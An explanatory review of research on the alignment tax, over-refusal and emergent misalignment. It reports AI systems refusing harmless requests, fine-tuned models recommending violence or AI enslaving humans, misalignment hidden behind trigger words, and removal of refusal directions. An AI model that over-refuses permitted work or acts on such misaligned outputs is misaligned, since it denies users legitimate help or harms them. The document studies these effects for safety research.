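In November 2026, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, reported results for DeepSeek reasoning models with between 1.5 billion and 671 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning, with an AI grader that rewarded the model for recognising harmful requests in its working, avoiding harmful content, giving an answer consistent with the working, and offering safe and useful advice. The model also practised mathematics, coding and general questions. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

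| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (mathematics) | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 92.8% | 93.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 39.8% | 33.7% |
| HumanEval (coding) | 89.6% | 90.2% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 48.6% | 50.4% |
| Average of these tests | 65.5% | 64.8% |
| Average of the safety tests | 44.0% | 92.8% |

Sun, Liu and colleagues say that their method effectively eliminates the capability loss from safety training. That fairly describes the average result, but the model lost 6 points on LiveCodeBench. They trained seven versions of this model with different safety methods, and all seven scored below the original on that test, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the loss. For the largest model, they report only one test of general ability, MMLU, on which accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

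Because of the extra practice, these figures also don't isolate the effect of safety training. When the 7-billion-parameter model was trained without the practice questions, it scored 90.6% on MATH-500 and 30.1% on LiveCodeBench. Practice therefore seems to have offset some of the capability lost to safety training, which is useful to a developer but hides part of the loss.

### Safety and capability as directions

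Young proposes a geometric explanation of why some safety training costs more than other safety training. Suppose that safety and one capability each have a direction in the model's activations, v and c, both of length one, with an angle α between them. Safety training moves the activations by δ. The safety gain is ΔS = v·δ, and the change in capability is ΔC = c·δ. Training usually penalises a model for moving far from its original behaviour, so δ has a maximum length, B. For any given change in capability, the largest possible safety gain is

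ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

If α = 120° and B = 1, then cos α = −0.5 and sin α = 0.87. Moving straight along the safety direction gives the largest possible safety gain, 1, but lowers capability by 0.5. If capability must stay the same (ΔC = 0), the formula gives a safety gain of 0.87, or 87% of the maximum. Giving up 0.25 of capability raises the gain to 0.96, and giving up another 0.25 adds only 0.04.

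Young defines the tax rate, τ, as the squared overlap between the two directions, (v·c)². With several capabilities, τ is the squared length of the part of v that lies in the space their directions span. The largest safety gain that leaves all the capabilities unchanged is B√(1 − τ). In the example, τ = 0.25, so √(1 − τ) ≈ 0.87, as before.

Squaring the overlap removes its sign, so a high tax rate can also mean that safety and capability rise together, as the table shows for B = 1.

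| Angle | Tax rate | Capability change at the largest safety gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | +1 |
| 60° | 0.25 | +0.5 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 |
| 120° | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 180° | 1 | −1 |

At 0°, the formula reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability improve by the same amount. Gains in safety come with nearly equal losses in capability near 180°, although Young describes angles near 0° as this hard case. To predict losses, a developer needs to know the sign of v·c as well as the tax rate.

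The theory has no experiments of its own yet. Young says it fits several earlier findings, including that reasoning declined more than other abilities in Huang and colleagues' study. But that study tested only reasoning, so it can't show that other abilities declined less.

### Why the tax might shrink in larger models

Young also predicts how the tax rate changes with a model's size. Some capabilities may overlap with safety because of what they involve. Writing persuasively and writing manipulatively, for instance, both depend on understanding what the reader believes. Young expects this overlap, τ₀, to remain however large the model is. Other capabilities overlap with safety only by accident, through superposition. With m such capabilities and d dimensions, the expected tax rate is roughly

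τ ≈ τ₀ + m/d

Forty unrelated capabilities would add about 0.01 to the rate in a model with 4,096 dimensions and about 0.0024 in one with 16,384. If the number of unrelated capabilities grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, their contribution to the rate stays the same.

The prediction rests on the assumptions that safety and each capability correspond to straight directions, that training moves the activations only a little, and that the directions of unrelated features are roughly random. The directions may rotate as training moves the model further from its starting point. Accidental overlaps are as likely to be positive as negative, so some of them would raise capability.

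Young suggests measuring the tax rate for each task in a family of models of different sizes. If the rate for a task keeps falling as models get larger, the overlap is accidental, and if it levels off, the overlap is probably part of the task. Results from Xie and colleagues allow a rough first comparison. On the three tests they used for both sizes, training on DirectRefusal lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score by an average of 47 points and the 32-billion-parameter model's by 26. This fits the prediction, but two models are too few to test it, and a drop in benchmark score is not the same as a tax rate.

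### Updates that leave general inputs alone

If training can make a model somewhat safer without reducing its capability, a method could try to make only the changes that do so. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) take this approach with reinforcement learning in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*.

1. They run 1,000 examples of common-sense, mathematics and coding tasks through the original model and record the inputs, K, that reach each weight matrix, W.
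2. They find the directions that these inputs barely use. Mathematicians call the directions with no use at all the null space.
3. At each training step, they calculate the update that would improve safety and keep only the part that lies in those directions.

The remaining update, Δ, satisfies ΔK ≈ 0, so (W + Δ)K ≈ WK and the layer gives almost the same output as before for the recorded inputs. For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and general tasks use only the first. If the full safety update would add 3 to the first weight and 4 to the second, the method adds only the 4. An input of (1, 0) from a general task then gives the same output as before, while an input of (1, 1) from a harmful request gives an output 4 higher.

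Niu and colleagues tested the method on two small models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the rate of harmful answers fell from 34.2% to 16.8% for Llama and from 41.9% to 19.5% for Qwen. Most scores on seven tests of general ability changed by less than 1 point. The largest drop in points was in Llama's win rate on instruction following, from 96.2% to 93.2%. Llama's accuracy on olympiad problems fell by about an eighth, from 5.7% to 5.0%.

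Both models had already had safety training. Before the experiment, each gave harmful answers to less than 1.5% of the requests in AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. Keeping the loss of capability small is easier in such models than in s1.1-32B, which gave harmful answers to 60% of harmful questions.

Niu and colleagues also ran something close to the control that most studies lack, training some copies of the models on preferences about safety and others on preferences about helpfulness. Both used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Llama's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 75.4% to 62.6% after the safety training and to 60.0% after the helpfulness training. Much of Llama's loss therefore seems to come from the training method or the data rather than from safety itself. Qwen lost about 1 point in both cases.

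Protecting general abilities also reduces safety. When Niu and colleagues increased the sample from 500 examples to 2,000, general scores improved but the models became less safe. A larger sample uses more directions, which leaves fewer for the safety update. A stricter definition of "barely use" had the same effect.

### Updates that leave general scores alone

Sun, Zhang and colleagues use a looser restriction called orthogonal gradient projection. They protect the model's average performance on 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones, rather than trying to keep each layer's output the same.

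For each set, they calculate the gradient, which is the direction in weight space that changes the model's error on those examples fastest. They turn the two gradients into perpendicular directions of length one, u₁ and u₂, and remove both from the safety update, g:

g′ = g − (g·u₁)u₁ − (g·u₂)u₂

A small step along g′ leaves the average error on both sets almost unchanged. The gradients shift as the weights change, so the program recalculates them every 30 steps in ordinary fine-tuning and every 5 steps in DPO. Qwen's accuracy on short factual questions ended at 3.6% with recalculation and 1.0% when the team calculated the gradients only once.

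The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after fine-tuning on refusals. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Test | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Weight averaging | Gradient projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | 44.8 | 90.5 | 66.7 | 87.4 |
| Following instructions | 64.3 | 57.3 | 61.7 | 63.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.5 | 72.0 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
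| Short factual questions | 3.3 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Coping with deliberately altered text | 77.6 | 69.5 | 73.8 | 69.7 |

Projection kept nearly all of the safety gain and most of the general ability, whereas averaging lost about half of the safety gain. But projection barely helped on the last test, where averaging did better. When the team fine-tuned Qwen and then used DPO, projection slightly lowered the general knowledge score, to 70.6% compared with 72.1% without it.

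The paper's headline figure makes the improvement look broader than it was. In that two-stage training, projection raised Qwen's "average performance gain" from 34.0% to 42.7%. The gain is the mean relative change over ten tests, so a test with a very low starting score can dominate it. About 7.5 points of that increase came from short factual questions, where accuracy was 0.5% without projection and 3.0% with it.

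Both restrictions also discard changes that would have improved general abilities, because they remove every change along a protected direction, whatever its sign. Sun, Liu and colleagues correct the safety update only when it conflicts with the update for reasoning. In their tests on the 7-billion-parameter model, removing this correction lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on MATH-500 and 1.2 on LiveCodeBench.

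### Which abilities "no loss" covers

A claim that safety training caused no loss of capability depends on which abilities the developer protected during training and which they tested afterwards. It can be hard to predict which abilities a given set of examples will protect. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen with only the helpfulness examples to protect its abilities, its accuracy on short factual questions was 1.2%. Using only the truthfulness examples gave 3.7%, as one might expect, but using 200 school mathematics problems gave 3.4%, although they have little to do with factual recall.

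Testing only some of a model's abilities can miss damage to the others. Suppose safety training damages 5 of a model's 100 abilities, and a developer tests 7 chosen at random. The chance that all 7 are undamaged is about 69%.

The same model can get very different scores for one ability in two papers. Niu and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 74.8% of problems from a large collection called MATH, while Xie and colleagues report 19.2% for the same model on MATH500, a sample of 500 of those problems. The difference probably comes from how each team prompted the model or marked its answers. If a developer's tests before and after safety training aren't identical, a change in score that the developer would blame on the training could have a similar cause.

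Ordinary tests may also miss losses that appear only when a question activates the model's safety training. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, looked for such losses using harmless questions that sound sensitive. They compared four large open models with copies from which they had removed the direction associated with refusal, and had an AI judge pick the more helpful answer. They defined the loss from safety training as the percentage of comparisons that the altered copy won.

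This loss in capability was larger in most of the five other languages tested, including Chinese and Arabic, than in English. On two of the three question sets, little of the loss came from refusals. The original models usually answered, but their answers tended to contain less practical detail and cover less of the subject than those of the altered copies. The altered copies are only a substitute for the models before safety training, since removing a direction can have side effects. Still, a developer who tested only mathematics and coding in English would have missed the difference between the original models and the altered copies.

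## Refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones

Safety-trained models sometimes refuse harmless questions that sound sensitive, or answer them less fully. Such a question might ask how to kill a frozen program or where to shoot a portrait at sunset. Researchers call this behaviour over-refusal, and XSTest, released in 2023, is a well-known test for it. A developer who wants a model to answer these questions usually also wants it to keep refusing harmful requests.

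A refusal rate alone may not show whether the model recognised any harm, chose to decline, or could have done the task at all. For example, a damaged model that refused every request it failed to understand would look safe on a test that counted only refusals. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, uses one AI judge to decide whether an answer shows awareness of the specific danger and another to decide whether it declines. It calls a refusal without such awareness "blind".

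A model can refuse more requests without losing ability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for approved organisations. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), by the blogger paddo, the previous version of Fable scored lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, because of its cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Fable and Mythos had identical weights, so the model hadn't lost any ability, but someone who saw only the two scores could mistake this over-refusal for an alignment tax.

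### One threshold and two kinds of error

Suppose a model gives every request a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and refuses when the score is above a threshold. Harmless requests that sound sensitive score 40 on average and harmful ones score 60, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. A second model is better at telling them apart, so its averages are 30 and 70. All the numbers are invented, and the table shows the errors each model would make if its scores in each group were normally distributed.

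| Threshold | First model: harmless refused | First model: harmful answered | Second model: harmless refused | Second model: harmful answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 31% | 7% | 7% | 0.6% |
| 50 | 16% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| 55 | 7% | 31% | 0.6% | 7% |

Moving the threshold reduces one error and increases the other. Better discrimination reduces both.

A model can err by refusing harmless requests or by answering harmful ones. If a developer reports only one of these error rates, readers can't tell whether the other rose or fell. For example, if over-refusal falls from 16% to 7%, the share of harmful requests that the model answers could have risen to 31% or fallen to 0.6%.

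### Judging the answer instead of the request

A model can also do something between answering in full and refusing. Before GPT-5, OpenAI mostly trained its models to do one or the other, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how this approach can fail. They asked o3, in two wordings, for the technical details of setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model answered one in full and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious.

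For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to judging the safety of the answer, a method it calls safe completions. Fine-tuning examples first teach the model to choose between a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one reward model then scores how helpful the answer is, h, and another scores how safe it is, s, both from 0 to 1:

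reward = h × s

Here are some possible answers to a question on which full details could be dangerous, with invented scores.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full details | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| General guidance | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The formula multiplies the safety and helpfulness scores, so a completely unsafe answer gets zero, however helpful it is. Averaging the two scores could give the same answer up to 0.5.

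To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that were meant to differ only in their safety training. Both answered about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts on sensitive subjects, and an AI grader scored the answers. The version trained on safe completions was safer than the other when the user's intent was unclear, and about as safe when the intent was clearly harmless or malicious. On a scale of 1 to 4, its safe answers were also slightly more helpful for harmless and unclear requests, and more than a point more helpful for malicious ones.

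The large gain on malicious requests is weak evidence about over-refusal. A flat refusal scores 1 on that scale and a refusal with concrete alternatives can score 3, so a model could gain two points while refusing the same requests. The small gain on harmless requests is more relevant. The new version also did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit activities, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably less severe.

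Human reviewers then compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's safety rules.

| Model | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Test model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Test model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe completions) | 90% | 56% |

The first two rows suggest that a model can become more helpful on sensitive subjects without becoming less safe. They are better evidence than the comparison of o3 with GPT-5, because those two models differ in much more than their safety training.

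Some users, such as licensed technicians, would still get less help from GPT-5 than from o3. GPT-5 declined to give any numbers even for the more innocent wording of the pyrotechnics question, and instead pointed to professional standards and offered a blank template for the calculations.

### Error rates in 2026

Recent models can make both errors very rarely on their developers' own tests. *Section 8*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, compares that model with the earlier Opus 4.6.

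| Model | Harmful requests handled badly | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.73% | 0.71% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2.16% | 0.06% |

Nearly all of the extra failures involved illegal or controlled substances. Mythos Preview handled more than 25% of those requests badly, compared with under 5% for Opus 4.6. This looks like the effect of a higher threshold, but a general change in threshold would probably have affected other subjects too.

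Later Claude models show mixed results. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Opus 5 still handled harmful requests safely at a high rate and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. But when Anthropic tested cybersecurity requests in Claude Code, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 and also refused more harmless ones.

Over-refusal also depends heavily on the subject. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology research prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the time on 12 harmless prompts, each asked five times, and 100% of the time on borderline ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. DeepSeek R1 refused nothing in either group, so it did not distinguish between them either. Wording also mattered, as Amazon's Nova Pro refused 0.6% of the prompts in their original form and 86.7% under one of four alternative framings.

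Separate safeguards can add to the model's own refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when outside testers tried Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, one group saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, and another saw them on about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi quotes part of Anthropic's explanation. Anthropic had decided to make some hidden safeguards visible to users, which makes them easier to work around, so it expected to block more harmless requests until its classifiers improved.

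Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that Fable's safeguards now block fewer requests by mistake than they did when Fable 5 launched. Anthropic still chose a wide safety margin because the new model is better at cybersecurity, and it accepts that some harmless uses will fail. The card also reports that the model rarely over-refused, but that result comes from tests of Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, so it leaves out many of the refusals that ordinary Fable users would see.

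### Recognising harm without acting on it

Recognising a harmful request and refusing it may also be separate steps inside a model. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, looked for two directions in the activations of three small open models, one meant to track whether a request is harmful and the other whether the model refuses. The two directions were nearly opposite in early layers (cosine about −0.9), but in late layers they overlapped little more than random directions do.

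Wu and colleagues then strengthened each direction separately. They strengthened the harm direction on 100 prompts that could be read as either harmless or harmful, and counted how often the model read the prompt as harmful and then refused. They strengthened the refusal direction on 100 ordinary prompts that no model had refused before.

| Model | Ambiguous prompts read as harmful | Refused among those | Ordinary prompts refused |
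|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42 | 4 | 96 |
| Mistral-7B | 74 | 69 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96 | 90 | 18 |

The last column shows that a model can refuse when there is no harm to recognise. The strength of this effect varied by model, with Llama refusing 64% of a second set of harmless prompts, Mistral 6% and Qwen 28%.

The evidence for recognising harm without refusing comes mainly from Llama, which usually wrote something grim and added a warning. This may have been reasonable, since half of the prompts invited a story and a grim story isn't necessarily a harmful answer. In the paper's examples, Llama did refuse prompts that asked for instructions, such as how to make someone sleep. Mistral and Qwen refused more than 90% of the prompts they recognised as harmful, so recognition usually led to refusal in those models, even though the directions for recognition and refusal were close to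 perpendicular in late layers.

*SafeDepth* (2026) gives clearer examples from a system that varies how much computation it uses for each token. In two cases, a probe halfway through the network strongly identified a prompt as harmful, but altering one later decision about the computation changed whether the final answer was safe.

The right fix for over-refusal depends on its cause. If a model mistakes a question about killing a frozen program for a threat, it needs to get better at recognising harm. If it recognises that the question is harmless but refuses anyway, the problem is in how it uses that judgement to decide whether to refuse.

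### Whether safety has its own place in the network

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested five Llama and Qwen models and found no linear subspace (a set of directions and their combinations) that served safety alone. If there were one, a developer could protect it and change the rest of the network freely. Such a subspace seemed possible because several studies have found that refusal in open models depends on a small number of dimensions.

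Researchers took the strongest directions of the weight change that alignment training had made to each model and used them as a candidate safety subspace. They also built candidates from models they had trained only on safe answers. Then they fine-tuned models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each weight change that lay inside the candidate subspace. This preserved more of both the improvement in mathematics and the harmfulness than keeping the same amount of change in random directions did. The candidate directions strongly affected behaviour in general rather than safety in particular.

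The next test mixed the two kinds of data, with 20% harmful examples. Training on the mixture raised Qwen-2.5 7B's accuracy in mathematics from 74% to 81%, but also its harmfulness score from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale of 1 to 5. Ponkshe and colleagues tried to undo the harm by removing the candidate directions from the change in weights. Across the models, harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness about as fast, with a smaller loss of accuracy.

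They also measured how much the changes from different kinds of training overlapped. Harmful training overlapped most with training on mathematics, although one might expect it to overlap most with alignment training, which it partly undoes. Similarly, the activations for two sets of harmful prompts sometimes had less in common with each other than with those for ordinary mathematics problems.

Features that detect harm can overlap with features that represent the language of the text. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) found average cosines between the two of about 0.30 in a Llama model and 0.34 in a Qwen model, measured in the late layers, where the safety signals were strongest. The overlap was weaker in Gemma. Yoon and colleagues found that safety training affects helpfulness differently in different languages. The overlap might be one reason, though neither study tested this.

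### Why fine-tuning does not stay perpendicular

A developer might still try to protect safety by fine-tuning a model's weights only in directions perpendicular to those that matter most for safety. In a model with billions of weights, training for an unrelated task should start out nearly perpendicular to those directions anyway. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that this protection doesn't last, because the direction of training changes as the weights change.

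A small example shows how. Let x be the change in the weights along a direction that helps with the new task, and y the change along a direction that matters for safety. Both start at zero, and fine-tuning tries to reduce the loss

L = −x − cxy

At the start, the loss falls fastest along x alone. Once x has grown, increasing y also reduces the loss, so training moves the weights along y at a rate of cx. Early in training, after time t, x is about t and y is about ct²/2. With c = 0.2, y is about 0.1 at t = 1 and 0.4 at t = 2. If the damage to safety is proportional to the square of y, doubling the training time multiplies the damage by about 16.

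Springer and colleagues prove a general version, in which the damage early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. They assume that safety depends on a few directions in which small changes have a large effect. They also assume that the curvature of the loss bends training towards those directions, which in the example means that c is not zero. They call the damage inevitable under these conditions, but they didn't measure the bending in real models because it would take too much computing.

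They measured how far fine-tuning moved two small models along the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, the models generally moved further on the datasets that made them more harmful. This fits the theory, but the movement could have had another cause. The pattern was unclear when they used LoRA, a common method that takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights.

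The earlier results on gradient projection also fit the idea that the sensitive directions shift during training. The method worked better when Sun, Zhang and colleagues kept recalculating the directions they were protecting.

### How both findings can be true

Refusal can depend on a few dimensions even if no set of dimensions is used only for safety. If the dimensions that control refusal have other uses, a developer can't freeze or remove them without affecting those uses too.

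The overlap measure that Ponkshe and colleagues used could also miss a small but important difference. It compares the strongest directions in two sets of activations or weight changes. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts each have 100 strong directions and share 99 of them. The overlap score would be 0.99 out of 1, but whether the model refuses could depend on the one direction that differs.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, propose a mechanism that fits both findings. They argue that a model's representations of harm are stored alongside its general knowledge, while a narrow route near the output turns those representations into refusals. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the share of harmful requests that models answered unsafely from almost zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%.

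The models still seemed to recognise harm afterwards. Signals for refusing grew stronger through the middle and late layers, but signals for complying started earlier and became stronger. A few safety examples restored the refusals. Starting the reply with a fixed refusal-style phrase could halve the number of unsafe answers without changing the weights, which would be hard to explain if the models had forgotten what was harmful.

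Guo and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on the harmless examples that conflicted least with safety. This weakened refusals about as much as fine-tuning on random examples did, so choosing data that looks safe at the start isn't enough. A developer who fine-tunes a model for a new task has to test its refusals again and may need to add safety examples. Those examples could make the model refuse more harmless requests, so the tests have to include harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

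## Narrow fine-tuning that changes a model's whole character

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can weaken a model's refusals and change how it answers unrelated questions. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. The fine-tuned model sometimes recommended violence or wrote that AI should enslave humans. They call this emergent misalignment. "Misaligned" means at odds with human values, and "emergent" refers to behaviour that appears mainly in larger models.

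### Six thousand examples of insecure code

The training data consisted of 6,000 coding requests, each with an answer. The requests didn't mention security, and each answer was code with a security flaw and no comment or warning. The original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, but after training it did so for more than 80% of new requests.

Betley and colleagues then asked both the original and the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values, and answers below 30 counted as misaligned. The original model gave no misaligned answers, while the fine-tuned model gave them about 20% of the time. For example, it suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband.

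The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. The paper's supplement reports almost no misaligned answers from GPT-4o-mini and very few from GPT-3.5.

Misaligned answers were more common when the questions resembled the training data. Asking for answers as Python code raised the rate in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected. Betley and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on number sequences written by a model instructed to be evil. These sequences often contained numbers such as 666. The trained model gave misaligned answers mostly when the question also began with a list of numbers and asked for a short list in reply. Training can also produce a model that is misaligned only when the user's message contains a particular word, so tests that don't include the word could miss the problem.

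### The same code with a different request

Training on secure code didn't have this effect, so fine-tuning on code isn't enough to cause it. Training a model to comply with harmful requests didn't have this effect either. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused such requests, so a developer who tested only refusals might not notice the change.

In the most informative control, the code was the same but the user asked for security flaws, for example to teach a class. This training didn't produce similar misaligned behaviour. Betley and colleagues conclude that the intent implied by the answers matters as well as their content. Someone who puts flawed code in an ordinary program without a warning is probably careless or malicious, but supplying the same code for a security lesson is helpful.

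Suppose that the model could be playing either a careful assistant or a malicious one, and that the malicious one starts with a probability of 1%. With an ordinary request, the careful assistant writes flawed code 1% of the time and the malicious one 80% of the time (invented numbers). After one flawed answer, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the malicious assistant to

(0.01 × 0.8) ÷ (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 45%

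After two, it is 98%. If the user asks for flawed code, both assistants would supply it equally often, so the probability stays at 1%. Fine-tuning could have a similar effect without performing this calculation if it strengthens whichever character best explains the answers, as Marks and colleagues' persona selection model suggests.

Training data may not have to be malicious to make a model misaligned. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on harmless but unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and these models gave some misaligned answers too. Training on popular tastes didn't have this effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model still treats the unusual answers as a sign of malign intent, but the answers may simply make the model more like an eccentric character, who is also more likely to express extreme views.

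### Persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked inside GPT-4o for changes that could explain the spread. The OpenAI team first fine-tuned the model on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and each set made it broadly misaligned. After training on bad car advice, for instance, it suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Rewarding bad answers in reinforcement learning could have the same effect, so the model doesn't need to see examples written by someone else.

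The team then searched for the features responsible.

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, using pretraining text.
2. They ran 44 test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 latents whose activation had risen most.
3. They steered the original model towards these latents and misaligned models away from them, limiting the strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.
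4. They examined the texts that most activated the ten latents with the strongest effect.

The most effective latent responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards by asking it to play a character. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models better behaved. Several of the other latents responded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

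These features suggest that a model may learn to give bad car advice by strengthening a character it already represents, which would also bring out the character's other habits. The duck-style experiment showed the same pattern with an association the researchers had planted, but here the association seems to come from ordinary text.

Later work supports that origin. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The team also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant directions before any model has become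 misaligned, so they can't merely be a result of the harmful training.

The toxic persona is probably only part of the explanation. Strengthening it made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but didn't increase its factual errors, while strengthening one of the sarcasm features did. None of the fine-tuned models showed the same mix of bad behaviours as strengthening any single feature produced. Harmful training also weakens some features, and OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that strengthening several of these can make a misaligned model behave well again.

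### Reversing the change with good data

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-4o model they had trained on insecure code on secure code for 35 steps, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. They report this as 120 examples, though 35 steps of four examples would be 140. Fine-tuning on good health advice worked almost as well, reducing misaligned answers to 0.5%.

The model retrained on good health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Good data from another subject may mainly suppress the spread, so a developer who also wants to remove the narrow habit should use examples of the same task. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours hadn't fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

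Mixing in good data from the start also helps. Misalignment appeared when 75% of the code examples were insecure, and when 25% of the health examples were wrong. The toxic persona feature became more active at only 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero, so it could serve as an early warning. But the team chose this feature because it tracked a known problem, and it might not reveal a different one.

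### How consistent the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) argue in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that emergent misalignment is less common than the first results suggest. The original researchers had picked their eight questions because the answers were interesting. The rate of misaligned answers was 20% on those questions but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 new prompts, each the beginning of a sentence for the model to finish. They trained 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, twice each, and scored the answers from 0 to 10. Comparing the two versions of each model separates the effect of the flaws in the code from the effect of fine-tuning in general. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the open models showed a statistically significant effect in both runs. The table gives the difference in score between the secure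 and insecure versions for those two and for three that showed a significant effect in one run.

| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

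The count of two consistently affected models depends heavily on the test for significance. Llama-3.1-70B changed more on average than Qwen3-235B, yet Qwen3-235B counts as consistently affected and Llama-3.1-70B does not. The results support a link with model size (correlation 0.67), but not the sharp threshold at 200 billion parameters that Schreiber and Goldstein propose.

The subject of the training data also matters. All 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned by the same measure, partly because the test includes questions about human safety, which are close to the training task. Only seven of the 12 became less truthful on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

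Schreiber and Goldstein think that developers can often avoid the problem by stopping training sooner. In the seven runs in which insecure code caused misalignment, the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average by the last checkpoint before the misalignment became significant. Outside researchers can't access GPT-4o's intermediate checkpoints, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead cut its learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the coding performance. With medical advice, misalignment appeared after the models had learned about 39% of the task on average, and stopping early enough to prevent it always left them with less than 90% of the skill.

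Other results are less encouraging. Betley and colleagues thought early stopping was unlikely to work, because their Qwen model kept improving at the coding task after misalignment began to grow. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one task, and none improved broad alignment while matching or lowering the training loss. These results can be consistent with the more encouraging ones, because a model may write insecure code nearly every time while its loss is still falling. A developer who needs only the skill could stop training at that point, but this probably won't work for one who wants the closest possible fit to the training data.

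Zhang and colleagues also found that the overlap between a model's activations on the training prompts and on the test questions, measured before fine-tuning, helps predict which questions the model will later answer badly. This may explain why questions in the form of code or number lists produced more misaligned answers. A developer could use the overlap to decide which questions to test first.

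### Training good behaviour that spreads

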